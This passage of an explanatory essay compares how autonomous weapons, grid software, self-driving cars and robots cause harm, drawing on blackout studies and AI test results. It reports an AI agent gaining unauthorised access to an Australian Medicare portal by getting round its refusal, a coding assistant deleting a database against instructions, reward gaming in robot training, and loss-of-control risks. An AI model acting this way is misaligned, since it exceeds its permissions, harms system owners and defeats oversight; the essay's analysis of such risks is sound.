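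Their evidence so far concerns people more than machines. Lewis describes how analysts in Afghanistan studied several hundred incidents, found what was causing civilian casualties and advised commanders to change their planning and tactics. Casualties fell, partly because soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure. He takes this as a reason to look beyond the final decision to fire, and CNA's *Latest News* reports that an earlier study of his calls the usual focus on that decision "too narrow". But people were still choosing the targets in Afghanistan. The same research found that drones were more likely to cause civilian casualties than aircraft with pilots on board, which nobody had recognised before. Those drones had human operators, so the finding isn't evidence against autonomy, but it does show that we can't assume a newer weapon is safer for civilians without data on the casualties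 it causes.

### What the war in Ukraine can tell us

Both sides' claims are hard to test because outsiders rarely know whether a weapon chose its own target. Anews notes that public information doesn't always show how much people were involved in an attack. The same drone may fly under human control or on its own, and its wreckage looks the same either way. Armies keep such details secret, and manufacturers have an obvious reason to exaggerate.

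Much of the autonomy reported from Ukraine is partial. A pilot picks a target, and software steers the drone over the last stretch if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. That could spare some bystanders, since fewer drones crash in random places. But a pilot who has lost the link can't call off the attack if the software locks on to the wrong car. No public figures show which effect is larger.

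Activists say armed drones that can strike independently have already been used in a few places but not widely, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. In the best-known earlier claim, a UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya. It said the Turkish-made Kargu-2 could attack without a data link to its operator, but it did not establish that a Kargu-2 had selected a target on its own or killed anyone that way.

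By late 2026, no mass friendly-fire incident of the kind Scharre fears had become public. This is only weak evidence against him, because few uses have been confirmed and an army would probably hide such a failure. The fighting in Ukraine can't settle the escalation argument either, because the two sides were already in a full-scale war before these drones arrived. It also doesn't support the claim that machines spare civilians. Testing that claim would require figures on civilian deaths per strike for autonomous and human-controlled weapons, used in similar places against similar targets, and nobody has published them.

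### Geneva, November 2026

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's seventh review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 and ended without an agreement to negotiate binding rules.

The participants instead gave a group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. The experts are to recommend in 2028 whether it should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Brazil and six other countries had proposed starting negotiations, and 163 states had backed a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly's First Committee in October. But the convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Activists blamed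 Russia and the United States in particular. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible.

According to Anews, the International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and to restrict all others. The ban on targeting people would cover a drone that hunts people over a town, but not the Phalanx or the Patriot, which killed three aircrew while defending against missiles. For weapons like these, the restrictions would matter more than the bans. Since 2021, the Red Cross has proposed limiting the types of target, the area and duration of use, and the scale of use. Until states agree on new rules, the general law of war applies, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take precautions. The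 EU's AI Act does not cover military uses.

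## What could a learning system do to a power grid?

A power grid stores very little of the electricity it carries, so power stations have to produce what customers are using at each moment. If supply falls short, the generators slow down slightly and the frequency of the current drops below its standard value, which is 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. Too much supply raises the frequency. Automatic devices disconnect a generator that strays too far from the standard frequency, because it could be damaged. During a shortage, each disconnection reduces supply further. As a last resort, other devices cut off some customers to keep the power on for the rest. Engineers call this load shedding.

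Lines can fail in a similar chain. When one goes out of service, its power shifts almost instantly to the remaining lines, which is more dangerous when demand is high because they have less spare capacity. Suppose three identical lines share a load equally, and each can carry 100 megawatts (MW). If each carries 60 MW and one fails, the other two carry 90 MW each and the grid keeps working. If each carries 80 MW, the remaining two must carry 120 MW each, and protective devices may switch off ("trip") both.

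Protective devices typically disconnect a short-circuited line in about a tenth of a second, but an operator needs minutes to read the screens, phone a neighbouring control room and decide what to do. Because failures can spread faster than people can respond, operators can usually stop a cascade only before it starts.

### How far a failure spreads

The simplest model of a cascade works like a model of an infection. If each failure causes k further failures on average, one initial failure leads to k failures in the next round, k² in the round after that, and so on. The expected total, including the first failure, is

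1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. The last column of the table also assumes that the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for independent chance events.

| k | Expected total failures | Share of first failures that spread no further |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% |

Raising k from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the expected total by ten but hardly changes how often a fault stops by itself. An operator who sees mostly small incidents could easily miss the difference. If k reaches 1, the model no longer gives a finite average. A real cascade then stops only when there is no grid left to fail or when it reaches a part that has separated from the rest.

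A learning system could therefore do harm in two ways. It could start a failure, for instance by switching off the wrong line. It could also raise k by running lines closer to their limits to save money, without making any single decision that looks like a mistake. The model is crude, because k usually rises during a cascade as the remaining lines take on more load. It also counts all failed components equally, whether they serve a whole city or nobody.

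### The silent alarm in Ohio

On 14 August 2003 a cascading failure left about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario without power. A joint US–Canadian task force traced its origins to Ohio, where the alarm program in the control room of the utility FirstEnergy stalled at 2.14 pm without anyone noticing. The server running the program failed about half an hour later. The control software then moved the program, still stalled, to a backup server. The backup gave little protection because it ran the same flawed program, and it failed after 13 minutes.

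Between 3.05 and 3.41 pm, three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and tripped. The operators received no alarms, and they discounted telephone warnings from outside because their screens looked normal. Just before 4.06 pm another major line tripped, and within about seven minutes the cascade had spread as far as New York and Ontario. The task force estimated that cutting off 1,500 to 2,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron beforehand might have prevented the blackout, which cut off 61,800 MW.

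The operators had nearly two hours to act, but they didn't know that anything was wrong. The alarm program was ordinary software that didn't learn and only informed people, yet its failure contributed to one of the largest blackouts in history. A learning system can therefore do harm even in an advisory role, especially if people stop checking its output.

### Twenty-four seconds in Spain

The blackout of 28 April 2025 was much faster. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel, which blamed several interacting factors. This blackout came from excessive voltage, whereas large blackouts usually involve too little power or overloaded lines. Lightly loaded lines push the voltage up, and other equipment has to counteract this by absorbing reactive power. If it absorbs too little, the voltage rises until generators disconnect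 to protect themselves.

That morning, Spanish and French operators had damped swings in the flow of power across the grid, but their measures also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), 355 MW of generation in Granada disconnected at 12:32:57, followed within 20 seconds by another 727 MW in Badajoz and 928 MW across five provinces. The lost generators had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage climbed further and more of them disconnected. By 12:33:21, all the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected.

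The three large losses came to 2,010 MW. According to Digital Substation, a trade website, Spain lost its whole load of 25,638 MW and Portugal lost its 5,900 MW, so the initial losses were about 6 per cent of the load eventually lost.

Some safeguards were unsuited to this kind of failure. Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers, started in both countries but couldn't stop the collapse. It helps when power is short, but it also takes load off the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. Spain had large coils, called shunt reactors, that could have absorbed more reactive power, but staff had to switch them on by hand. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of their capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest. Many solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. Spain also let its 400-kilovolt lines run at up to 435 kilovolts,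 which left little margin before generators disconnected. Portugal's limit was 420 kilovolts.

None of the causes that ENTSO-E lists involves a learning system. The slow manual switching is an argument for more automation, and heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* names the lack of automation as a factor. But a switch that connects a coil when the voltage passes a set limit doesn't need to learn, and engineers can test it much more thoroughly than a neural network.

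### How many people did the blackouts kill?

Officials confirmed eight deaths from the Iberian blackout, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Four resulted from carbon monoxide poisoning or fires, which can happen when people run generators indoors or light candles. Such counts leave out people who died because an ambulance came late or a carer couldn't reach them. To include these indirect deaths, researchers compare deaths from all causes with the number they would expect without a blackout. Blackouts also disable other machines that people rely on, as when a power cut stalled Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

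*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used Spain's daily death-monitoring system, which covers 94 per cent of the population, and found 147 more deaths than expected over three days. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 35 fewer deaths to 330 more, so the excess could be chance. Among 162 similar three-day periods in spring, 11 others had a larger excess.

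*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates 167 extra deaths in Spain over the same three days, with a 95 per cent interval of 28 to 300. Women aged 85 or over account for 98 of them. The paper found no clear increase in Portugal. Konstantinoudis and Riou trained statistical models on deaths in 22 Spanish and Portuguese regions from 2010 to 2024 and used the one that best reproduced daily deaths. The models allowed for age, sex, temperature, public holidays and the COVID-19 pandemic.

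The two Spanish estimates are close, but they don't independently confirm each other because both are based on deaths in the same country on the same days. Over a full week, the estimated excess falls to 72 deaths, with an interval from 202 fewer than expected to 319 more. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have, and that the extra days add statistical noise. If the first explanation is right, the loss of healthy life per death was far smaller than the 15,000 days in the patrol robot example.

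A study of the 2003 blackout by Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell, which covered only New York City, found that accidental deaths rose 122 per cent and other deaths rose 25 per cent. It compared deaths during the blackout with those a statistical model predicted for ordinary days, and estimated about 90 extra deaths.

| | North America, 2003 | Spain and Portugal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | About 50 million | Over 50 million |
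| Duration | Up to four days in parts of the US, with rotating cuts in Ontario for over a week | About 10 hours, up to 16 in places |
| Estimated extra deaths | About 90 in New York City alone | 147 or 167 in Spain over three days, no clear increase in Portugal |

The estimate for New York is about 11 deaths per million residents, roughly three times Spain's 3.4. Heat may explain part of the difference, because New York lost power in August and Spain on a mild spring day. Restoration times also varied, and *Blackout in Spain* reports that the country had only 55 per cent of its supply back at 22:55, more than ten hours after the collapse. A blackout lasting several days in a severe winter could kill far more people than either of these did, so neither is the worst credible outcome for a grid.

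### What learning systems do on grids now

Grid operators already use AI to monitor lines, isolate faults and forecast supply and demand, according to RAND. A bad forecast can do harm even if the forecasting model doesn't control any equipment. If a model predicts 28,500 MW of demand and customers use 30,000 MW, the operator needs another 1,500 MW at short notice. Reserve power stations would normally cover the shortfall at some expense, but if reserves were already low, the operator might have to cut off customers.

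Other systems advise control-room staff. NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from an American national laboratory, presents eGridGPT, a chatbot intended to process power-system information quickly and help operators. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account of a 2026 industry panel, describes three AI deployments moving from pilot projects into regular use, though OATI is a software vendor and has an interest in making such projects sound mature.

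The Dutch grid operator TenneT has a tool that suggests how to reroute power by changing connections inside substations. Simple changes of this kind could reduce congestion on lines by 10–20 per cent, according to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2025). The tool covers only eight substations and works a day ahead, because its conventional calculations are slow. Its developers propose using machine learning to speed it up.

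With these tools, people still make the decisions about the high-voltage grid. Systems in customers' buildings act more autonomously. RAND describes some that adjust heating and cooling automatically and others that wait until evening to start a washing machine. A mistake in one house has little effect on the grid, but if a shared flaw starts a million machines in the same second, and each draws two kilowatts, demand jumps by 2,000 MW. Continental Europe should withstand that, because it keeps fast reserves for a sudden imbalance of about 3,000 MW. Two million machines would add 4,000 MW and exceed those reserves. Makers can greatly reduce the danger by giving each machine a random delay, provided that the flaw doesn't also disable the delay.

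### Tests on a simulated grid

Researchers test learning controllers on Grid2Op, a program that simulates a power grid. De Jong and colleagues used a small test grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. Every five minutes, a controller could change the connections inside one substation to relieve overloaded lines. The team trained neural networks to imitate slower programs that simulate many actions to find a good one. A day counted as a failure if the grid could no longer carry enough power to its customers.

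The researchers then disabled lines at random, twice a day for four hours each time, choosing lines that had never been disabled in the networks' training. The networks completed between 84 and 88 per cent of the days, depending on their design. With no intervention, 54 per cent of the days were completed. A network trained on those outages completed 93 per cent, so unfamiliarity lowered the others' completion rate by between five and nine percentage points.

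The simplest network chose the same action as the slower program 77 per cent of the time on familiar outages, but only 35 per cent of the time on unfamiliar ones. It still completed 84 per cent of the days, probably because several actions often work equally well. How often a controller copies an expert may therefore be a poor measure of whether it keeps the power on.

The best network's result rose from 88 to 91 per cent when an automatic check simulated each proposed action before it was carried out and rejected those that would overload a line. The check increased the network's decision time from about 4 to 16 thousandths of a second, while the most thorough search program took 4.7 seconds. When that program took over whenever a line was overloaded, the two together completed about 95 per cent. A quick automatic check can therefore catch some of a learning system's mistakes where a person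 would be far too slow.

We shouldn't apply the failure rate of one day in six or eight to a real grid. Real grids don't lose a major line for four hours twice every day, and their operators can change power stations' output, which these controllers couldn't. A national grid is also much larger and more complicated than one with 14 substations.

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) tested a controller on the same type of small grid by giving it false measurements without altering the grid itself. In one test, every five-minute step had a 20 per cent chance of introducing a new random error, which lasted half an hour on average. The controller kept the grid running about 95 per cent as long as usual.

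It did much worse against a second program trained to choose the most damaging moments and false readings. It survived for less than 30 per cent of its normal time, although the interference changed only about 53 decisions in every 1,000. These are averages from 35 simulated runs of up to 28 days each. The random errors are the better guide to accidental harm because they resemble faulty sensors, whereas the trained interference resembles a deliberate attack.

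Requiring a dispatcher's approval should stop some bad actions, especially if the dispatcher sees each action's predicted effect and how confident the AI is, as Tjhay and colleagues propose. But if the dispatcher sees the same false measurements as the AI, a wrong recommendation may look sensible.

### When many operators use AI

A controller that works well alone may behave differently when others react to it. *The use of AI for improving energy security*, a peer-reviewed RAND study (van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues, 2024), reviewed existing applications of AI on grids and modelled some of them. It lists risks such as cyberattacks, unexplained actions, unethical decisions and dependence on one supplier.

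RAND says the team modelled a bitterly cold week in Europe. AI that adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10 per cent. Shifting demand to other times of day improved reserves but had little effect on prices, and automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing. These results measure how useful the applications are when they work.

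Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, asked what happens as more operators adopt AI. In their model, some players generate power and others buy it for groups of customers. One player at a time may change its amount. Each tries to increase its own payoff, which falls sharply if total supply and demand don't match. A player chooses action a with probability

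e^(T × u(a)) ÷ the sum of e^(T × u) over all the actions it considers

where u is the payoff and T sets how strongly the player favours better actions. Good choices are likely, but a poor one remains possible. The players with AI consider every available amount, while those without it consider only amounts close to their current one.

The researchers ran each version 50 times for 1,000 rounds, with between one and 12 AI users on each side of the market. With few AI users, the system settled near its best possible performance. As their number grew, more runs dropped to a much worse state, and none recovered after settling there.

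Suppose, for example, that a generator is producing 500 MW. Without AI, its next output can be only 480 to 520 MW, so its worst mistake is 20 MW. With AI, its next output can be anything from zero to 1,000 MW, so a rare bad choice can remove 500 MW. If the other players can together add only 20 MW a turn, they need 25 turns to replace the lost power, and another large mistake may happen before they finish.

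Tapia and colleagues also tested AI that let players act more often, lose contact less often or pick the best option more reliably. None of these caused the same drop. Restricting the AI users to small changes prevented the drop, but performance then settled below the best level the system reached with few AI users.

The "AI" in this model is a player with a wider range of choices, and it doesn't learn. The result is therefore a warning about large, uncoordinated changes, whether people or machines make them. The system could drop in the same way when every player had the full range, as in the older model that the researchers adapted. They couldn't fully reproduce that model's published results. Their working paper, which has not gone through peer review, is inconsistent about whether three or six AI users on each side worked best.

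The model also has no lines that can overload and no cascading failures, so a drop in performance means lower combined payoffs for the players, not a blackout. RAND's popular account calls it a simulation of "a working power grid", which makes it sound much more realistic than it is. The suggestion to limit how far an AI can move in one step is still sensible, because a limit reduces the damage from unforeseen mistakes.

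### Data centres are a separate risk

AI can also strain a grid simply by using electricity. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) had its highest-level alert in force over data centres and other large computing loads. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that NERC examined 33,282 MW of operating data centres. Grid models couldn't predict how 77 per cent of that load would behave during a disturbance.

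If a brief fault makes many data centres switch to their own backup power at once, the grid suddenly has too much supply, and its frequency and voltage can rise. The effect would be the same whether the computers were running chatbots, storing photographs or mining cryptocurrency. This harm comes from the size of the load and the settings of its protective equipment, so it shouldn't count as a failure of a learning system.

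NERC issued an alert telling utilities and grid operators to collect details of how quickly data centres change their power consumption and how their equipment responds to faults. The alert does not create binding rules. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, said that NERC's guidance should reflect the technical limits of the equipment and should not single out one industry.

### Sorting uses by risk

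The risk from a learning system depends heavily on its job, so utilities need a way to tell minor uses from dangerous ones. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organisation, has started a project called SAFERai.power to develop one. According to T&D World, the project will produce a framework that covers failure modes, levels of autonomy, safeguards and tiers of use. It will also provide templates for suppliers and utilities to document a system's risks, and an open-source toolkit for assessing them. More than 25 organisations have joined as founding members, including large utilities, NERC, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

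EPRI's project offers common methods, while the EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for some AI used in critical infrastructure. RAND also calls for regulators to set up protected environments where power companies can test AI before using it, and to require the companies to report any use of it in the electricity system. These reports would also help EPRI's project, since utilities can't judge how often a type of system fails if each knows only about its own cases.

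Much will depend on how EPRI defines the tiers. If it graded systems by autonomy alone, an alarm program would rank near the bottom because it controls nothing, even though one such program left operators in Ohio unaware of a growing emergency. A better grading would also include how many people lose power if the system is wrong and whether operators have another way to notice the error.

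## Does it matter that the system learns, or that it has a body?

A system can cause serious harm without learning or having a body. The alarm program that stalled in Ohio in 2003 had neither feature, yet it contributed to a blackout that affected about 50 million people. Learning mainly changes how likely a system is to fail, while the severity of a failure depends mostly on what the system can move, switch or send. For example, a neural network may steer a patrol robot into stranger mistakes than a hand-written program would, but it doesn't change the robot's 191 kg weight, which affects how badly a collision could injure someone.

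### Unfamiliar situations

A learned system can fail when it meets something unlike its training data. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven learned driving models on 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. The routes in each pair had the same road and traffic, but one contained a familiar situation and the other a changed version of it, such as an animal crossing instead of a pedestrian. The models' success rates were on average 22.8 per cent lower on the changed routes.

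The drop looks worse if we count failures. PlanT 2.0, the model that did best on familiar routes, succeeded on 85 per cent of them and on 58 per cent of the changed ones, so its failure rate nearly tripled, from 15 to 42 per cent.

In one test a wall blocked the road, usually with a full-size picture of a road printed on it. The four strongest models fell from nearly perfect scores to zero. One of them uses lidar, which measures distance with laser light and so can't register a picture as open road, but it also drove on. In another test the same model detected a vehicle blocking its way and still planned to continue at full speed. Better sensors would not have helped there, because the fault was in how the model used the information.

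A hand-written planner lost only 1.8 per cent on the changed routes, but the comparison was unfair because Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover the new situations. The simulator also gave it exact data on its surroundings, but so it did for PlanT 2.0, which did much worse. The hand-written planner's main advantage was probably that its programmers knew what was coming. On a real road they wouldn't, and a hand-written program can fail just as badly in a situation for which nobody wrote a rule.

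A system can also fail at a task without doing harm. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) reports that a robot that did well in a familiar layout failed every attempt at all five tasks when objects swapped places. A robot arm that closes on empty air has failed completely but hurt nobody, while a car that fails as badly may kill its passengers.

Engineers can reduce this weakness. *AutoAgent0* (2026) added software to three learned driving models that refines how they perceive the scene and plans a way out of difficult situations. All three improved on the *Fail2Drive* routes, and their driving scores rose more on the unfamiliar ones. Where there was no room to steer around an obstacle, many of the avoided collisions ended with the car standing still. Stopping is a good result for one car, but the stoppage in Wuhan showed that it can be a problem when many cars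 in a fleet do it.

### Badly specified goals

Many systems learn by trial and error, adjusting their behaviour to earn a higher score. If the score doesn't quite match what people want, the system can raise its score without doing the job better. Cornell University's *Be Careful What You Tell Your Robot to Do, Expert Warns* (2017) reports an example from a lecture by Daniel Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington. A household robot told to clean up as much dirt as possible might start making messes so that it has more to clean up.

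*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) tested a similar idea in a toy simulation with two strategies, hiding the dirt and carrying it to a bin. Over 20 random layouts, hiding the dirt averaged 24.0 points on the stated goal and none on the real one, while carrying it to the bin averaged 23.9 and 3.6. Training a program only on the stated score would therefore do almost nothing to favor real cleaning. The test doesn't show that a program would discover the trick by itself, because people wrote both strategies.

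*CriticHack* (2026) trained a robot on a drawer task using scores from Robometer, a learned model that rates the robot's progress visually. Before this training, the robot succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and acted on the wrong object in 14.1 per cent. Both figures rose in all five training runs. When the robot was trained instead on the simulator's record of whether it had completed the task, success rose at least as much and wrong-object failures stayed level. Everything else was the same, so the visual score must have caused the extra mistakes. A second visual scoring model had the same effect in three more runs.

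A maker that counted only successes would have seen steady improvement. In a separate comparison that started with a more capable robot, the visual score led to 5.3 ± 2.8 percentage points more wrong-object failures than a score based on task completion.

Opening the wrong drawer seldom hurts anyone, but a patrol robot could learn something worse. If its maker rewarded it for distance covered and penalised it for every bumper alert, it might learn to push past people just gently enough not to trigger the bumper. Collisions would then become more common, but they wouldn't appear in the robot's own records. Even so, the robot's weight and top speed would limit how hard it could hit anyone.

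### Changes after approval

A safety test covers the version that somebody tested. *CriticalScenes* (2026) shows how much a later change can matter. A driving program called SparseDrive picks its route from 18 candidate paths. In a test of 2,000 simulated runs through dangerous situations, it collided in 52.7 per cent. The researchers then gave it 27 paths to choose from without retraining it, and the collision rate rose to 57.0 per cent. After they trained this larger version on artificially generated dangerous scenes, the rate fell to 28.2 per cent. (All these rates are far above those on real roads, because the test consists of situations that easily end in a crash.)

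One change made the program more dangerous, and the next more than halved its collisions. The retrained version also followed the reference routes less closely than the original, so an inspector who judged the program by how well it matched those routes would have preferred the original, which crashed almost twice as often.

An improvement on average can also hide worse results in some situations. When the researchers retrained a second program, UniAD, its overall collision rate fell from 66.7 to 65.2 per cent, but frontal and side collisions became a little more frequent.

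Learning mainly makes faults harder to repair. A programmer who finds a faulty rule can often correct that rule alone, whereas retraining a neural network to remove one fault may introduce another, and checking for new faults lengthens the correction time. Learning can also raise severity when a maker sends one retrained model to every machine overnight, but hand-written updates spread the same way, and the eight F-22s that failed at the date line had ordinary software. Machines that keep learning in use are less likely to fail together, but no single repair will fix them all.

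Still, hand-written software is not necessarily safer than software that learns. People wrote the rules that led Patriot batteries to misclassify aircraft, and people chose the one-second braking delay in the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg. Waymo's cars, which rely heavily on learning, have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers by the company's own count. Weld suggested in his lecture that self-driving cars might help prevent 1.3 million road deaths a year. That is about the worldwide total, so it is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

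### What a clean test can establish

Suppose a system passes every test. How often could it still fail? If it fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time, we set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

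p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95 per cent upper bound, which means that a system with a failure rate above 3/n would have produced such a clean record less than one time in 20. It does not mean that the true rate is 3/n, or that there is a 95 per cent chance that it is lower.

The patrol robot from the earlier example passes 1,000 people a day, 300 days a year. The table shows how long it would have to work without failing to detect anyone.

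| Passes without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30 days |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 years |

Common failures are therefore far easier to rule out than rare disasters. To show that such robots kill somebody less than once in a thousand years of operation, a maker would need 3,000 robot-years without a death, which would take 500 robots six years. Showing that a machine fails disastrously less than once in a million years would take three million machine-years without such a failure. Grid operators can't run that test, so they have to limit the damage a failure could do.

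The rule also depends on conditions that real tests often don't meet. The trials must be independent, which 10,000 passes by the same few shoppers in one corridor are not. They must also resemble the place where the machine will work, and *Fail2Drive* shows how quickly a good record becomes less informative when they don't. The system must also stay the same throughout. Waymo drives about four million miles a week. If a company with that mileage changed its software every four weeks, each version would cover 16 million miles. Even if a version caused no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate would be about 19 per 100 million miles, 17 times the American average. Most of the behaviour probably carries over from one version to the next, so the older miles are still useful evidence, but engineers have to judge how much weight to give them.

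Trying an update on a few machines first has the same limitation. In the earlier example, a flaw injures one person per 1,000 hours of driving. If ten cars try the update for 48 hours, they drive 480 hours in total and have a 62 per cent chance of injuring nobody. If that happened, the company would install the flawed update in all 500 cars. The trial is still worth running, because it puts far fewer people at risk and might reveal the flaw through near misses.

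*Science of Safe AI* notes that formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program obeys a stated rule, can give guarantees that testing can't. But it works poorly on large systems and needs a rule that mathematics can express. "Never exceed 3 mph" is easy to express, but "never hit a child" requires a mathematical description of how a child looks to a camera, which nobody has. A monitor can instead observe the system while it runs, but it often has no independent way to check what is in front of the machine.

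### Brains and effectors

The assumption about bodies is partly true. *Embodied AI* (2025) points out that AI systems with bodies can more easily cause immediate physical damage than purely virtual ones. For example, a patrol robot can knock over a toddler.

Weld said that "brains don't kill" and that the harm comes through "effectors", the devices or systems that an AI can operate. He thought that an AI in control of a power grid or stock trading, which needs no body of its own, could do tremendous damage. The most dangerous effector, in his view, might be a humanlike hand, because it could ultimately build anything else.

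This explains the differences between our four settings better than whether the system has a body does. A body makes harm possible but also limits it. A robot has to be next to somebody to hit them, and people nearby can often see what is happening and pull the victim away. A program that switches on a million washing machines at once has no such limits. Weld's remark about the hand is harder to assess. A hand works at roughly human speed and needs materials, so the switch seems more dangerous for now.

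His list of effectors should also include people. If people reliably act on a system's output, as the Patriot crew did when they shot down the Tornado, the system can do nearly as much harm as if it controlled the equipment directly.

### An agent in a government portal

Software can also reach systems that nobody meant it to enter. On 18 June 2026, an AI agent run by OpenAI was researching public spending on medicines when it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, it found a way around the portal's refusal to give it certain information.

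The known harm is small. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". Under the ISO/IEC definition, the incident may not count as harm, since nobody was hurt and there are no reports of damage. The British definition would include the cost of the investigation that followed.

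OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", so this was a failure in Scharre's sense, although to the portal's owner it looked like an intrusion by an outsider. Nobody was beside the portal to notice, the way a father would notice a robot on top of his son. OpenAI identified the activity weeks later, in a review that it began after its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company took "way too long" to inform his government. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and text messages that reveal delays and worry among officials in Canberra as well.

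The incident is good evidence that a software agent can get into a public system without permission and without anybody asking it to, but not that such an agent could black out a city. The portal was an old website for researchers that stored statistics and controlled no equipment, and we can infer little from access to files about whether an agent could operate a grid.

### Limiting context, reach and permission

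If a system's effectors determine how much harm it can do, restricting them is one way to reduce that harm. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes this for advanced AI systems. Researchers don't agree on which abilities would let an AI system escape human control, or how strong those abilities would have to be. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend that policymakers start with three things they can already limit.

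One factor is the deployment context, meaning where a system works and what job it does there. A program that transcribes an army's old documents and one that helps choose its targets both work for the military, but only the second is in a high-stakes context. Another factor is what the system can reach, such as the internet or an email account, called its affordances. The last is what it has permission to do with them. For example, a program might be able to read a social media site but not post on it. The advice at each step is to grant only what the task requires.

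The same limits would suit the four kinds of machine compared here, though Stix and colleagues had more general AI systems in mind.

| System | What it can operate | A limit that would reduce the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol robot | Wheels, camera, alarm | Walking pace, and no access to roads or stairs |
| Self-driving car | Steering, engine, brakes | Only streets and weather in which the maker has tested it |
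| Autonomous weapon | Warhead or gun | A small area, a short time and a narrow type of target |
| Grid program | Switches, or only an operator's screen | Small changes, each after an automatic check |

The *Playbook* lists critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development as high-stakes contexts. It says malfunctions there are not necessarily more likely, but are likely to have worse consequences. Citing Perrow, it adds that complexity and lack of time make malfunctions more likely to cascade. It would reject some uses whatever the benefits, including direct control of nuclear weapons.

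The list rests on thin evidence. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found only 12 scenarios concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Two of those involved infrastructure and two involved the military. Stix and colleagues added AI research partly because companies and researchers are focusing on it more, and partly because AI that speeds up its own development could have serious consequences. The list therefore reflects what experts worry about more than where AI has already done harm. The reasons for the list are stronger than the evidence, and they could justify adding other uses. EU cybersecurity law classes transport as a highly critical sector, so a robotaxi fleet large enough to block a city's ambulances might belong on the list too.

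Limits also have to be enforced technically, because a system may not follow instructions. The *Playbook* mentions a coding assistant that deleted an entire database after its user told it to change nothing. If the assistant had been able to read the database but not write to it, the same mistake would have done no damage. The Australian case suggests that weak technical barriers can also fail, so a system that doesn't need a connection is safer without one.

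Stix and colleagues acknowledge that every restriction makes a system less useful, and they expect economic and strategic pressure to loosen the limits as AI improves. They also warn that more advanced systems might persuade people to grant them wider access. A power utility, for example, could face pressure to loosen limits on a neural network that can choose an action in a few thousandths of a second. Making the network wait for a dispatcher's approval would lose nearly all of that speed, while capping the size of each change would preserve most of it.

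## How do safety standards and laws grade these uses?

An engineering grade usually determines how thoroughly a maker must analyse and test a machine, while a legal class determines which duties the maker has and when they begin. We can grade the same failure under several of these schemes to see what changes the result, although nobody designed them to rank patrol robots, cars, weapons and power grids against one another.

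### Severity and probability

The Department of Defense standard, MIL-STD-882E, has four severity categories. An injury is Negligible if it causes no lost workdays and Marginal if it causes at least one. A permanent partial disability is Critical. Any death is Catastrophic, as is a loss of $10 million or more. Catastrophic is the highest category, so an accident that kills a thousand people gets the same severity rating as one that kills a single person.

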